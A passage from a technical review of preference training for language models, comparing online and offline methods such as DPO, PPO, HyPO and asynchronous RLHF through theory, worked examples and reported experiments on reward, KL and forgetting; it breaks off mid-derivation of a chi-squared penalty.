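The expectation is over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. Suppose the reference policy opens a summary with "The" or "I", each with probability one half, and a good summary has reward 1 and any other has reward 0. If 20% of the continuations after "The" are good but only 5% after "I", then at $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy opens with "The" 63% of the time. To get this number right, the policy must learn how often each opening leads to a good summary, whereas a reward model only has to score finished summaries correctly.

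Offline training fits the policy directly, so it must learn all the token probabilities from the comparisons. Online training first fits a reward model and then looks for a policy that is optimal for it. If networks tend to learn simple functions when those fit the data, the reward model will be simple, and the search will cover only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training restricted to those policies would give the same result as online training, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction without first training a reward model.

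This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality because the online route adds no information about preferences. It needs fewer comparisons to reach a good policy because it rules out complicated policies. The explanation depends on networks tending to learn simple functions, which is widely observed but has not been proved for language models.

### Experiments on the rival explanations

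Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations on the same summarisation task. Tang and colleagues had concluded that on-policy samples are useful in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that one could in principle compute the optimal policy from the proxy without sampling. But that computation would have to cover every possible response, so sampling may still be necessary in practice.

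Another possible explanation is that offline losses fail to keep the policy near the reference policy, as Song and colleagues' theorem about unbounded KL suggests. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, in earlier work, adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap between online and offline methods, and both kinds of method in Swamy and colleagues' experiment used the same form of regularisation.

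Redundant data might also make the optimisation easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a sudoku easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers generated and labelled summaries for additional posts, nearly tripling the online training set, but the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against a general benefit from more redundant pairs, although the test added new posts rather than more samples for the original ones.

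Reward models might instead benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with a less varied dataset, in which the supervised policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO still improved on the offline DPO policy it started from, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation.

In the same experiment, online DPO starting from the supervised policy only roughly matched offline DPO. If learning a simple reward model first were enough to produce an advantage, we would expect it to help here too. The tie fits better with the view that closeness to the policy matters, because the offline pairs here came from the supervised policy itself.

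Finally, reward models may judge unfamiliar responses better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, policies used as reward models without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward models. The ordinary models classified held-out comparisons best and the DPO models worst, and the order was the same when each model had to choose the best of up to 25 summaries. They say this result still needs explaining, since all the models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. A difference in difficulty between judging and writing responses would explain it.

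### Tasks designed to remove the advantage

If judging and writing were equally hard, the online advantage should disappear. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are easier to write. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points. On full summaries with a model of the same size, the gain was 9.6 points.

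A further experiment made judging harder by replacing human preference with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A model that cannot see the human summary would need to have memorised it to judge correctly, and could then write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352 and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but other theories predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than fifty-word ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of what the policy might write, and fresh samples should help less. With ROUGE-L, the proxy may have been too inaccurate to rank fresh summaries, in which case any theory where online training relies on the proxy would predict no gain.

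In the same study, reward models with 1.4 billion parameters chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as 6.9-billion-parameter reward models did, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. But the reward models chose from at most 25 samples, which uses no more than 2.3 nats of KL. Gao and colleagues optimised much harder and found that larger proxy reward models gave higher peak reward. A small reward model may therefore be good enough at the start of a run but fail later.

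This theory predicts that the gap closes with enough human comparisons, because offline training should then learn the policy as well as online training does. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to close the gap, which may be right but leaves the prediction untested.

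### Better sampling after every round

A different theory starts from the responses that people or models are asked to judge. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that each round of online DPO can make the next round's comparisons more informative. They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

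where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of a response and training chooses the weights $\theta$. Preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and the optimal policy for the true KL-penalised objective has this form, with weights $\theta^*$. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs, a labeller ranks them according to the true preferences, and an exact DPO update on the new pairs gives the next policy.

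Suppose that the optimal policy's responses vary a great deal in some feature but the sampled responses hardly do. Comparisons of the sampled responses then reveal little about that feature's weight. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two variances, over all combinations of features. Let $C(r)$ be the worst value of this ratio for any sampling policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It is 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If $r_k$ is the distance after round $k$, then with high probability

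$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the constants and a logarithmic factor. A better policy has a smaller $C$, so the same number of comparisons brings the next policy closer still.

A rough example uses $A=1$, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 4 and batches of 3,000 pairs. The bound falls from 4 to 1.0 after one round, 0.05 after two and 0.02 after three. If all 9,000 pairs come from the starting policy, the bound is 0.58, and matching the online bound would take about 8 million pairs. But the batches have to be large enough. With batches of 150 pairs, the bound after the first round is 4.5, which is above the starting distance of 4, so it doesn't guarantee any progress.

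The general result has the same shape. Let $R$ be the starting distance and $\varepsilon$ the accuracy required. Up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of features, the comparisons needed are

$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{online: about } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

Online training needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch size on the order of $\max(C(R), R^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Poor coverage by the starting policy increases the data both methods need, but only in offline training does it also increase the extra data needed for each gain in accuracy. The offline figure is a worst case, which Kim and colleagues prove using a reference policy that rarely produces the responses that matter. It applies to every method that learns only from such a dataset, including DPO.

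They also show that, if coverage improves quickly enough, batches after the first can be smaller, except for the last. Large batches are most useful at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

The required batch may be very large. If true rewards are bounded at about 1, $R$ is roughly $1/\beta$, so $\beta=0.1$ gives $R=10$. The general upper bound on $C(R)$ is then $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Kim and colleagues point out that $C(R)$ can be much smaller than this bound, but they do not measure it for a language model.

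### New judgements or a fixed proxy

In this theory, each batch brings new information because the labeller applies the true preferences to responses that nobody has judged before. The theory therefore doesn't explain the results of Tang and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues, whose experiments used a fixed proxy.

Kim and colleagues also analyse a fixed reward model, which the policy learns from by matching differences between rewards. After $K$ rounds the error is at most the largest of three terms:

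$$\max\big\{\,\xi_n,\;\; R\,\eta^K,\;\; \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\,\big\}$$

The term $\xi_n$ falls roughly as $1/n$, and $\eta$ is below 1, so increasing $n$ and $K$ can make both $\xi_n$ and $R\,\eta^K$ arbitrarily small. The last term is the reward model's average error on the optimal policy's responses, and more sampling does not reduce it. If the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses, its training data covers the optimal policy's responses worst, so poor coverage still causes error through the proxy reward.

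These experiments also used fixed reward models. In one, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy learned to summarise Reddit posts from preference pairs labelled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The win rate and reward kept improving over five rounds of new samples. With five passes over the first round's pairs, performance levelled off early and even fell after the first pass. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general questions, three passes over fixed pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%, and three online rounds raised it from the same starting point to 45.4%.

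In both experiments, the online run received several times as many labelled pairs from the reward model. If we treat the reward model as the ground truth, the experiments match the setting of the theory, and the results agree with it. The results do not show that online runs make better use of a limited number of human judgements. Kim and colleagues also do not report KL.

An earlier result from Tang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this theory. In the mathematical version, each update minimises the loss exactly, so each policy depends only on the latest batch, and offline training on the last batch would recover the final policy. But when Tang and colleagues trained offline on responses from the final online policy, the win rate stayed low. This may be because they used IPO instead of DPO, but the more likely reason is that a network trained by gradient steps from the reference policy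 does not behave like an exact minimiser with fixed features.

### Finding the best response without exploration

Online learning often includes deliberate exploration, trying uncertain options to gather information. Most online preference training instead follows a greedy procedure with no such exploration. It fits a reward to the comparisons so far, reweights the reference policy by that reward and samples again. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the greedy procedure can be enough if the goal is only to identify the best response to each prompt.

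The main assumption is that the best response beats every other by at least some fixed margin in reward, for every reward function in the class being fitted. Small errors in the learned reward then leave the top-ranked response unchanged. The chance of an error large enough to change it falls as $e^{-cn}$ with the number of comparisons $n$, for some constant $c$. Adding up the expected losses over all rounds gives a finite total, because

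$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} e^{-cn} = \frac{1}{e^{c}-1}$$

The total loss of greedy online training stays below a fixed number, however long training runs. Kang proves that offline training also does well, reaching an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the comparisons come from the reference policy.

This result explains why exploration may be unnecessary, but it shows no advantage for online training. The proof even gives the online method a worse constant. For paired comparisons, allowing for the change in sampling weakens a key quantity by a factor of up to $e^{4B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest reward. The result is consistent with the advantage that Kim and colleagues derive, because they track the effect of coverage explicitly, whereas Kang's constants include it implicitly.

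Kang illustrates the theorems with a simulation of six possible responses. Online, the loss from choosing the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. Offline, with datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fitted the loss better than decay proportional to $1/n$. The margin assumption is harder to satisfy for summaries, since changing one word often barely changes quality. The theorems also assume new human judgements in every online round, and they concern the choice of the single best response, not the reward that a policy earns within a KL budget.

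### Where the learned reward is highest

Whether fresh samples help may depend on where the good responses are. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that online training maximises a learned reward better when the highest-reward responses lie outside the stored comparisons.

In the earlier example of summary length, if the learned reward peaks half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average length, 31% of that policy's summaries are longer than the peak. The stored pairs then show that longer is better up to the peak and worse beyond it, and moving the average there uses only 0.125 nats of KL. If the peak is at 2.5 standard deviations, only 0.6% of summaries are longer and the move uses 3.1 nats. An offline learner would have to extrapolate from pairs of mostly shorter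 summaries, while an online learner could generate longer ones as its average length increased. On this view, the online advantage should be small at low KL and larger when the reward keeps rising far from the reference policy.

The condition concerns the learned reward, not the true one. If the learned reward wrongly favours ever longer summaries, online training will optimise for that error more effectively than offline training and can produce a worse policy. Swamy and colleagues raise the related objection that reward models also make mistakes on unfamiliar responses, which leaves unexplained why they should generalise better than policies trained on the same data.

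### What the networks can represent

Either route can also have an advantage when the networks cannot represent the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the classical pipeline when both have unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. It scores a policy by its true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
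|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Both routes reach it | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | The classical pipeline does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, it can only approximate the optimal policy. DPO finds the best fit to preferences between the reference policy's responses, whereas the classical pipeline maximises the penalised reward on the trained policy's own responses, which is what the score measures. Online DPO cannot always close the resulting gap in score, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the true objective. When only the reward model is limited, the classical pipeline passes the reward model's errors to the policy, while DPO avoids them.

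If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, the classical pipeline and offline DPO tie, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem, but online DPO can beat both. Online DPO here receives labels based on the true preferences, so the result again does not apply directly to a fixed proxy.

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical case in which judging is easier to learn. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. Reward learning can use this sparsity to reach an error of about $k\ln d/n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, because the sparse structure is lost when the policy represents the reward. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these are 0.007 for reward learning and 0.1 for DPO. Reaching the smaller error requires a search over sets of features, which quickly becomes impractical. A more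 practical estimator guarantees an error of about $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$, which is 0.083 here and hardly better than DPO's.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that the online advantage shrank with larger policies because Tang and colleagues kept the proxy small. But Swamy and colleagues found that larger reward models made little difference at small budgets. Neither group measured how well its networks could represent the true reward or the optimal policy.

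### Staying close and forgetting less

Fresh samples may also change which of several good policies training finds. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training favours solutions with a small KL from the starting model. On-policy training can learn only from responses the model already gives with some frequency, so it tends to shift probability gradually among those.

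Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. The always-correct policy closest to the original model keeps B and C in their original proportions, at 75% and 25%, and has a KL of $\ln(1/0.4)=0.92$ nats. Rewarding correct samples pushes the model towards a policy like this. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give C leads to an equally accurate policy with a KL of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats.

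Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and used six unrelated benchmarks to test how well the models kept their earlier abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left those abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model.

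A small experiment tested whether KL accounts for the forgetting. A network was trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, so its later errors on clothing measured how much it had forgotten. Across training methods, a quadratic function of KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

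A further test separated the effect of KL from that of the training method. In the digit problem, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Fresh sampling is therefore one way to find a solution close to the original model, but well-chosen fixed data can also lead to one.

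Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite direction from the usual KL budget. In the example, this is infinite for both trained policies because neither ever gives answer A. If each policy instead gave a 1% probability to each answer it now avoids, the KL values would be 2.1 and 3.2 nats. Both directions rank the policies the same way here, but their law about forgetting does not directly apply to the KL budget.

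The evidence also has little bearing on offline preference training, because the main comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources. Preference training uses different data, and its loss measures changes relative to the reference policy. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neither offline nor online DPO lowered any of six general benchmarks below the starting model. Offline DPO scored slightly higher than online DPO on three benchmarks, by at most 1.6 points, and almost the same on a fourth.

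Training on a task with correct answers has a natural stopping point, which training on a learned proxy may lack. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs used a lot of KL, which shows that on-policy updates do not generally find the policy closest to the starting policy for a given reward.

### What each theory predicts

Unless otherwise noted, the table shows what each theory implies for training against a fixed proxy. Few of the papers discuss all three quantities, so several entries are inferences from the papers' assumptions.

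| Theory | True reward at equal KL | Peak | Effect of a bad proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging is easier to learn than writing | Probably higher online | Higher online if a simple rule can judge the task | The online advantage disappears |
| Coverage improves each round | Higher online with new judgements | Higher online with new judgements | Sampling cannot remove the proxy's error |
| The learned reward peaks outside the data | The online lead grows with KL | Higher online if the learned reward is right there | Online training pursues the error further |
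| A network cannot represent the answer | Depends on which network is limited | Depends on which network is limited | Offline training can win |
| On-policy updates stay close | Higher online | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Tang and colleagues found that online training reached higher reward than offline training at equal KL. Most of these theories predict that result, so it barely helps distinguish between them. Peak reward was also higher online, which is more informative. If on-policy updates helped only by avoiding unnecessary drift from the reference policy, offline training might reach the same peak at a larger KL, but it did not within their sweep. Avoiding drift is therefore probably not the whole explanation, unless the extra drift itself causes over-optimisation.

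To test the prediction that the lead of online methods over offline ones grows with KL, researchers need to know how far the best responses are from the stored ones. The experiments on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L report final scores without KL, so they don't show where the reward-KL frontiers lie.

The theories disagree most about what happens when the proxy is inaccurate, which is also where the evidence is weakest. A weak proxy could explain offline DPO's lead in Danish, but this is untested. A direct test would train proxies of different accuracy on the same comparisons, run online training against each, and plot gold reward against KL alongside a single offline frontier. If judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, the online lead should shrink steadily as the proxy gets worse. If the main danger is that the learned reward gives its highest scores to the wrong responses,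 online training should keep its lead at low KL and lose it at higher KL.

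## Methods between fully offline and fully online training

Fully online training needs a proxy and new responses before every update, so training waits while the policy generates them. Several methods try to keep some of its advantage while relaxing these requirements. Some train on responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Others keep the stored pairs and change the loss so that it restrains the policy more like online training does.

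### Refreshing the sampling policy less often

A developer can generate responses with a copy of the policy and replace that copy with the current version every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s=1$ and offline if the copy never changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues call training between these two extremes semi-online and test several values of $s$ with DPO.

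They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and on 1,000 chat requests from real users, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranks the responses. The offline runs used responses from the starting model, so their data came from the right model but went out of date as training progressed. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. (Two column headings in the paper's chat results seem to have changed places, and the figures here follow the order of a later table.)

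| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| DPO, every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
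| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

In mathematics, refreshing the copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one. The Math500 figures have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the online and semi-online runs are indistinguishable. Offline DPO scored about 5 points lower. On chat, refreshing every 10 updates came within 2 points of online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but was 7 points behind on Arena-Hard. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, the Arena-Hard difference was less than 1 point, so the 7-point gap may not be real.

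Training on the chat task, with the settings used there, was too unstable at an interval of 100 updates. Each update used 32 prompts, so 100 updates went through all 1,000 prompts about three times without a refresh. The mathematics runs had more than 250,000 problems available.

The mathematics runs differed in their reference policy as well as in the age of their samples. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference along with the sampling copy in the online and semi-online DPO runs, but kept the original reference in offline DPO. A moving reference limits only recent drift, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point. With a fixed reference, online DPO's answers became very short and its reward fell. The chat runs are a cleaner test of the effect of stale samples because they all kept the reference fixed, with $\beta = 0.01$.

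The paper doesn't report KL, so we can't tell from its results whether semi-online training gains more reward at the same KL. For chat, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted proxy reward on held-out prompts, so the table compares methods near their peaks. The drift was probably large, since online DPO on chat requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. This drop also shows that on-policy updates do not always preserve earlier abilities.

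The time saving comes from generating all the responses for an interval in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this saving to grow with $s$, but they give no timings.

### Stale samples on a plot of reward against KL

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured drift as well as reward. They trained Pythia policies to summarise Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model provided all the labels, and they trained a smaller proxy on those labels. In each round, the policy generated $N$ batches of summaries and was then updated once on each. The first update in a round was on-policy, and the last used summaries that were $N-1$ updates old. A run had 256 updates, so with $N=64$ the policy generated summaries in only four rounds.

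PPO's final win rate fell as $N$ rose, though $N=2$ did about as well as $N=1$. However, the runs with $N$ from 1 to 64 all followed about the same curve of win rate against KL. Stale samples slowed the policy's progress along this curve but did not lower the curve itself. Runs with stale samples ended with lower win rates partly because they had used less of their KL budget.

This finding depends on an indirect measure of KL. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the reference policy's perplexity on the trained policy's summaries, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For whole responses, the underlying quantity is

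$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the trained policy's entropy, a measure of its variety. If training reduces variety, perplexity misses some of the drift. In the earlier example of a policy that goes from giving A and B equally often to always giving A, the entropy falls by as much as the KL rises, so the perplexity doesn't change. The shared curve could therefore hide differences between runs that lost different amounts of variety.

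Stale samples hurt some losses more than others. PPO was the best method at $N=1$, but both PPO and RLOO, a simplified relative of PPO, deteriorated quickly as $N$ increased. Online DPO kept much more of its win rate, and at $N=4$ it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL than the other methods. Only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$.

DPO trains on two summaries per prompt and PPO on one, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning on the better of two summaries. This best-of-2 loss was not robust either, which suggests that training against the worse summary matters. Imitation also limits what a policy can learn from one round of samples. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy that reproduces the better of two old responses gains about 0.56 standard deviations of proxy reward and needs new samples to improve further. Best-of-2 did well on Tang and colleagues'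 shuffled data because those data already included preferred responses from late in an online run.

Larger policies were less sensitive to old samples. At 410 million parameters, runs with $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best result, but at 2.8 billion even $N=64$ stayed close to it. With a larger proxy, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL but was no less sensitive to old samples.

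### What asynchronous training saves

Generation and training can run at the same time if training tolerates slightly stale samples. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous system, one GPU generates responses with the current policy while the others train on responses from the previous step. On summarisation, asynchronous online DPO matched the win rate and KL of ordinary online DPO at all three policy sizes, and trained the largest policy about 25% faster.

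The same approach worked for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. The asynchronous and synchronous versions both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes with asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes with synchronous training. This is a 41% saving in time, equivalent to the 68% increase in speed that the paper reports.

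Some of this saving doesn't require stale samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation with training but keeps every sample on-policy.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then tried to use the time GPUs still spent idle. When generation was the bottleneck, they took two or three updates on each batch. The two smaller policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of samples, but policies of all sizes needed more KL for the same win rate. When training was the bottleneck, they generated four summaries per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This gave the same win rate in about half the time, again at a higher KL. In these tests, using somewhat old samples once did not change the win rate at a given KL, but both methods of using the idle time lowered it.

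*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for stability. Splitting a set of fresh responses into as many as eight batches did not by itself make training collapse, but about eight passes over the same responses made it unstable. Four passes were safe alone, but training could fail when they were combined with more batches.

### How old a sample can be

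Further evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where an inaccurate proxy does not complicate the results. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) kept the sampling model fixed for 10 iterations and reports no loss in performance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Magistral* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 4,096 responses always in progress, so several versions of the policy could contribute to a single response. Performance barely depended on batch size, as long as batches were large enough and each was used for only one update. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on mathematics and code while using fewer samples.

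Delays much longer than this need a correction. The standard one, importance sampling, weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. As samples get older, a few responses acquire enormous weights and dominate the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size, which for weights $w_i$ is

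$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 responses have equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100. If one has weight 100 and the others have weight 1, it is about 4. A collapse in $n_{\text{eff}}$ reliably predicted noisy updates. The method lowers the learning rate when $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise the noise. With these changes, training remained stable with samples 128 updates old.

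The safe number of updates varies because some updates move the policy more than others. Across these experiments, samples one or two updates old did no visible harm. Samples about ten updates old were usually safe with DPO or GRPO, and samples a hundred updates old were sometimes safe with a large dataset, a larger policy or a correction for noise. The effective sample size is a better guide than the number of updates because it depends on how far the policy has moved. Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did little harm fits this pattern.

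Longer rounds can also help if each one brings new labels. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) plots reward against KL for successive rounds of DPO that added online data. Each round achieved more reward at a given KL than the one before, and even the first did better than offline DPO, which had more stored data.

### Charging offline training for its drift

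The remaining methods keep the stored pairs. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues derived from their theorem about unbounded KL, adds the missing KL penalty to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The DPO loss uses stored pairs. For the KL term, the current policy writes new responses to prompts from the dataset, and nobody has to label them. The gradient of this term is

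$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Each update therefore pushes the probability of a sampled response back towards its value under the reference policy. HyPO uses more compute than DPO because it generates responses throughout training, but it needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses.

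Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one epoch on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO at both model sizes. The difference in win rate is well beyond the variation between seeds for the larger model, but only about twice its standard error for the smaller one. KL also grew less with HyPO than with DPO when training continued for five passes. On general chat, training only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. KL was not reported for that test.

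HyPO still had a lower win rate on the summaries than PPO had in earlier work. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. A KL penalty would not provide that benefit, because unlabelled samples can be used to measure how far the policy has drifted but not whether its new responses are good.

The evidence also doesn't show that HyPO raises the frontier. DPO's final policies used 45 and 69 nats of KL and may have been well past their peaks. An earlier DPO checkpoint at 27 nats might have done as well as HyPO, but for summaries the paper compares only the final policies.

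### Reweighting the stored pairs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tries to imitate online training without generating new responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that a preference loss contains a KL penalty if the current policy generated both responses. The penalty comes from the $h_\theta^2$ term seen earlier in the IPO loss, which is also approximately present in the DPO loss near the start of training. The average gradient of $\tfrac12 h_\theta^2$ is exactly twice the gradient of the KL for on-policy samples, but not for stored responses, and the mismatch grows as the policy changes.

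Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each stored pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the reference policy generated the pairs and assigns nonzero probability to every response the trained policy could generate, the weighted average equals the average over pairs newly sampled from the trained policy. The method can therefore simulate online training in expectation, using probabilities that DPO already computes.

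The difficulty is severe variance. If rewards are normally distributed and the policy has moved $K$ nats along the ideal path from the second section, the effective sample size for pairs is about $e^{-4K}$ times the number of pairs. A dataset of 92,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 1,700 fresh ones at 1 nat and only about 31 at 2 nats. At 30 nats, it would contain essentially no information about the current policy's responses.

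Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight at a constant $\epsilon$. (The paper's formula takes the larger of $w$ and $\epsilon$, which would make $\epsilon$ a floor, but the text describes a cap.) A low cap reduces noise but also moves the loss further from its online counterpart. The highest win rate, about 92%, came with $\ln\epsilon = 1$, which limits each pair's weight to about 2.7 times its weight in ordinary DPO.

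With such a low cap, the method mostly reduces the influence of pairs whose responses have become less likely under the policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the bad policy gave them probabilities of 15%, 5% and 80%. The stored pair of A and B then has a weight of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac19 = \tfrac1{27}$, so it has almost no further effect on the policy. But C is in no stored pair, so no weight can bring its probability back down. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio of trained to reference probability fell during training, and they describe the result as an implicit form of early stopping.

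The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Reddit summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its variants reached their highest win rate after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as KL kept rising. The weighted version's KL stopped rising at about 30 nats, and its win rate did not decline. At $\beta = 0.1$, it had both a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods, so its advantage there did not come only from stopping early. In a separate test on Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

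### Penalising large ratios more heavily

A policy with a small KL can still make a few responses enormously more probable than before, as in the examples of heavy-tailed error. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such large probability ratios can greatly amplify a small error in the learned reward.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, adds a penalty that is much more sensitive to large ratios. Write $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The chi-squared divergence is

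$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]$$

Adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ to the usual KL penalty and solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives $r = \beta(z+\ln z)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the loss is DPO with an extra term for each response:

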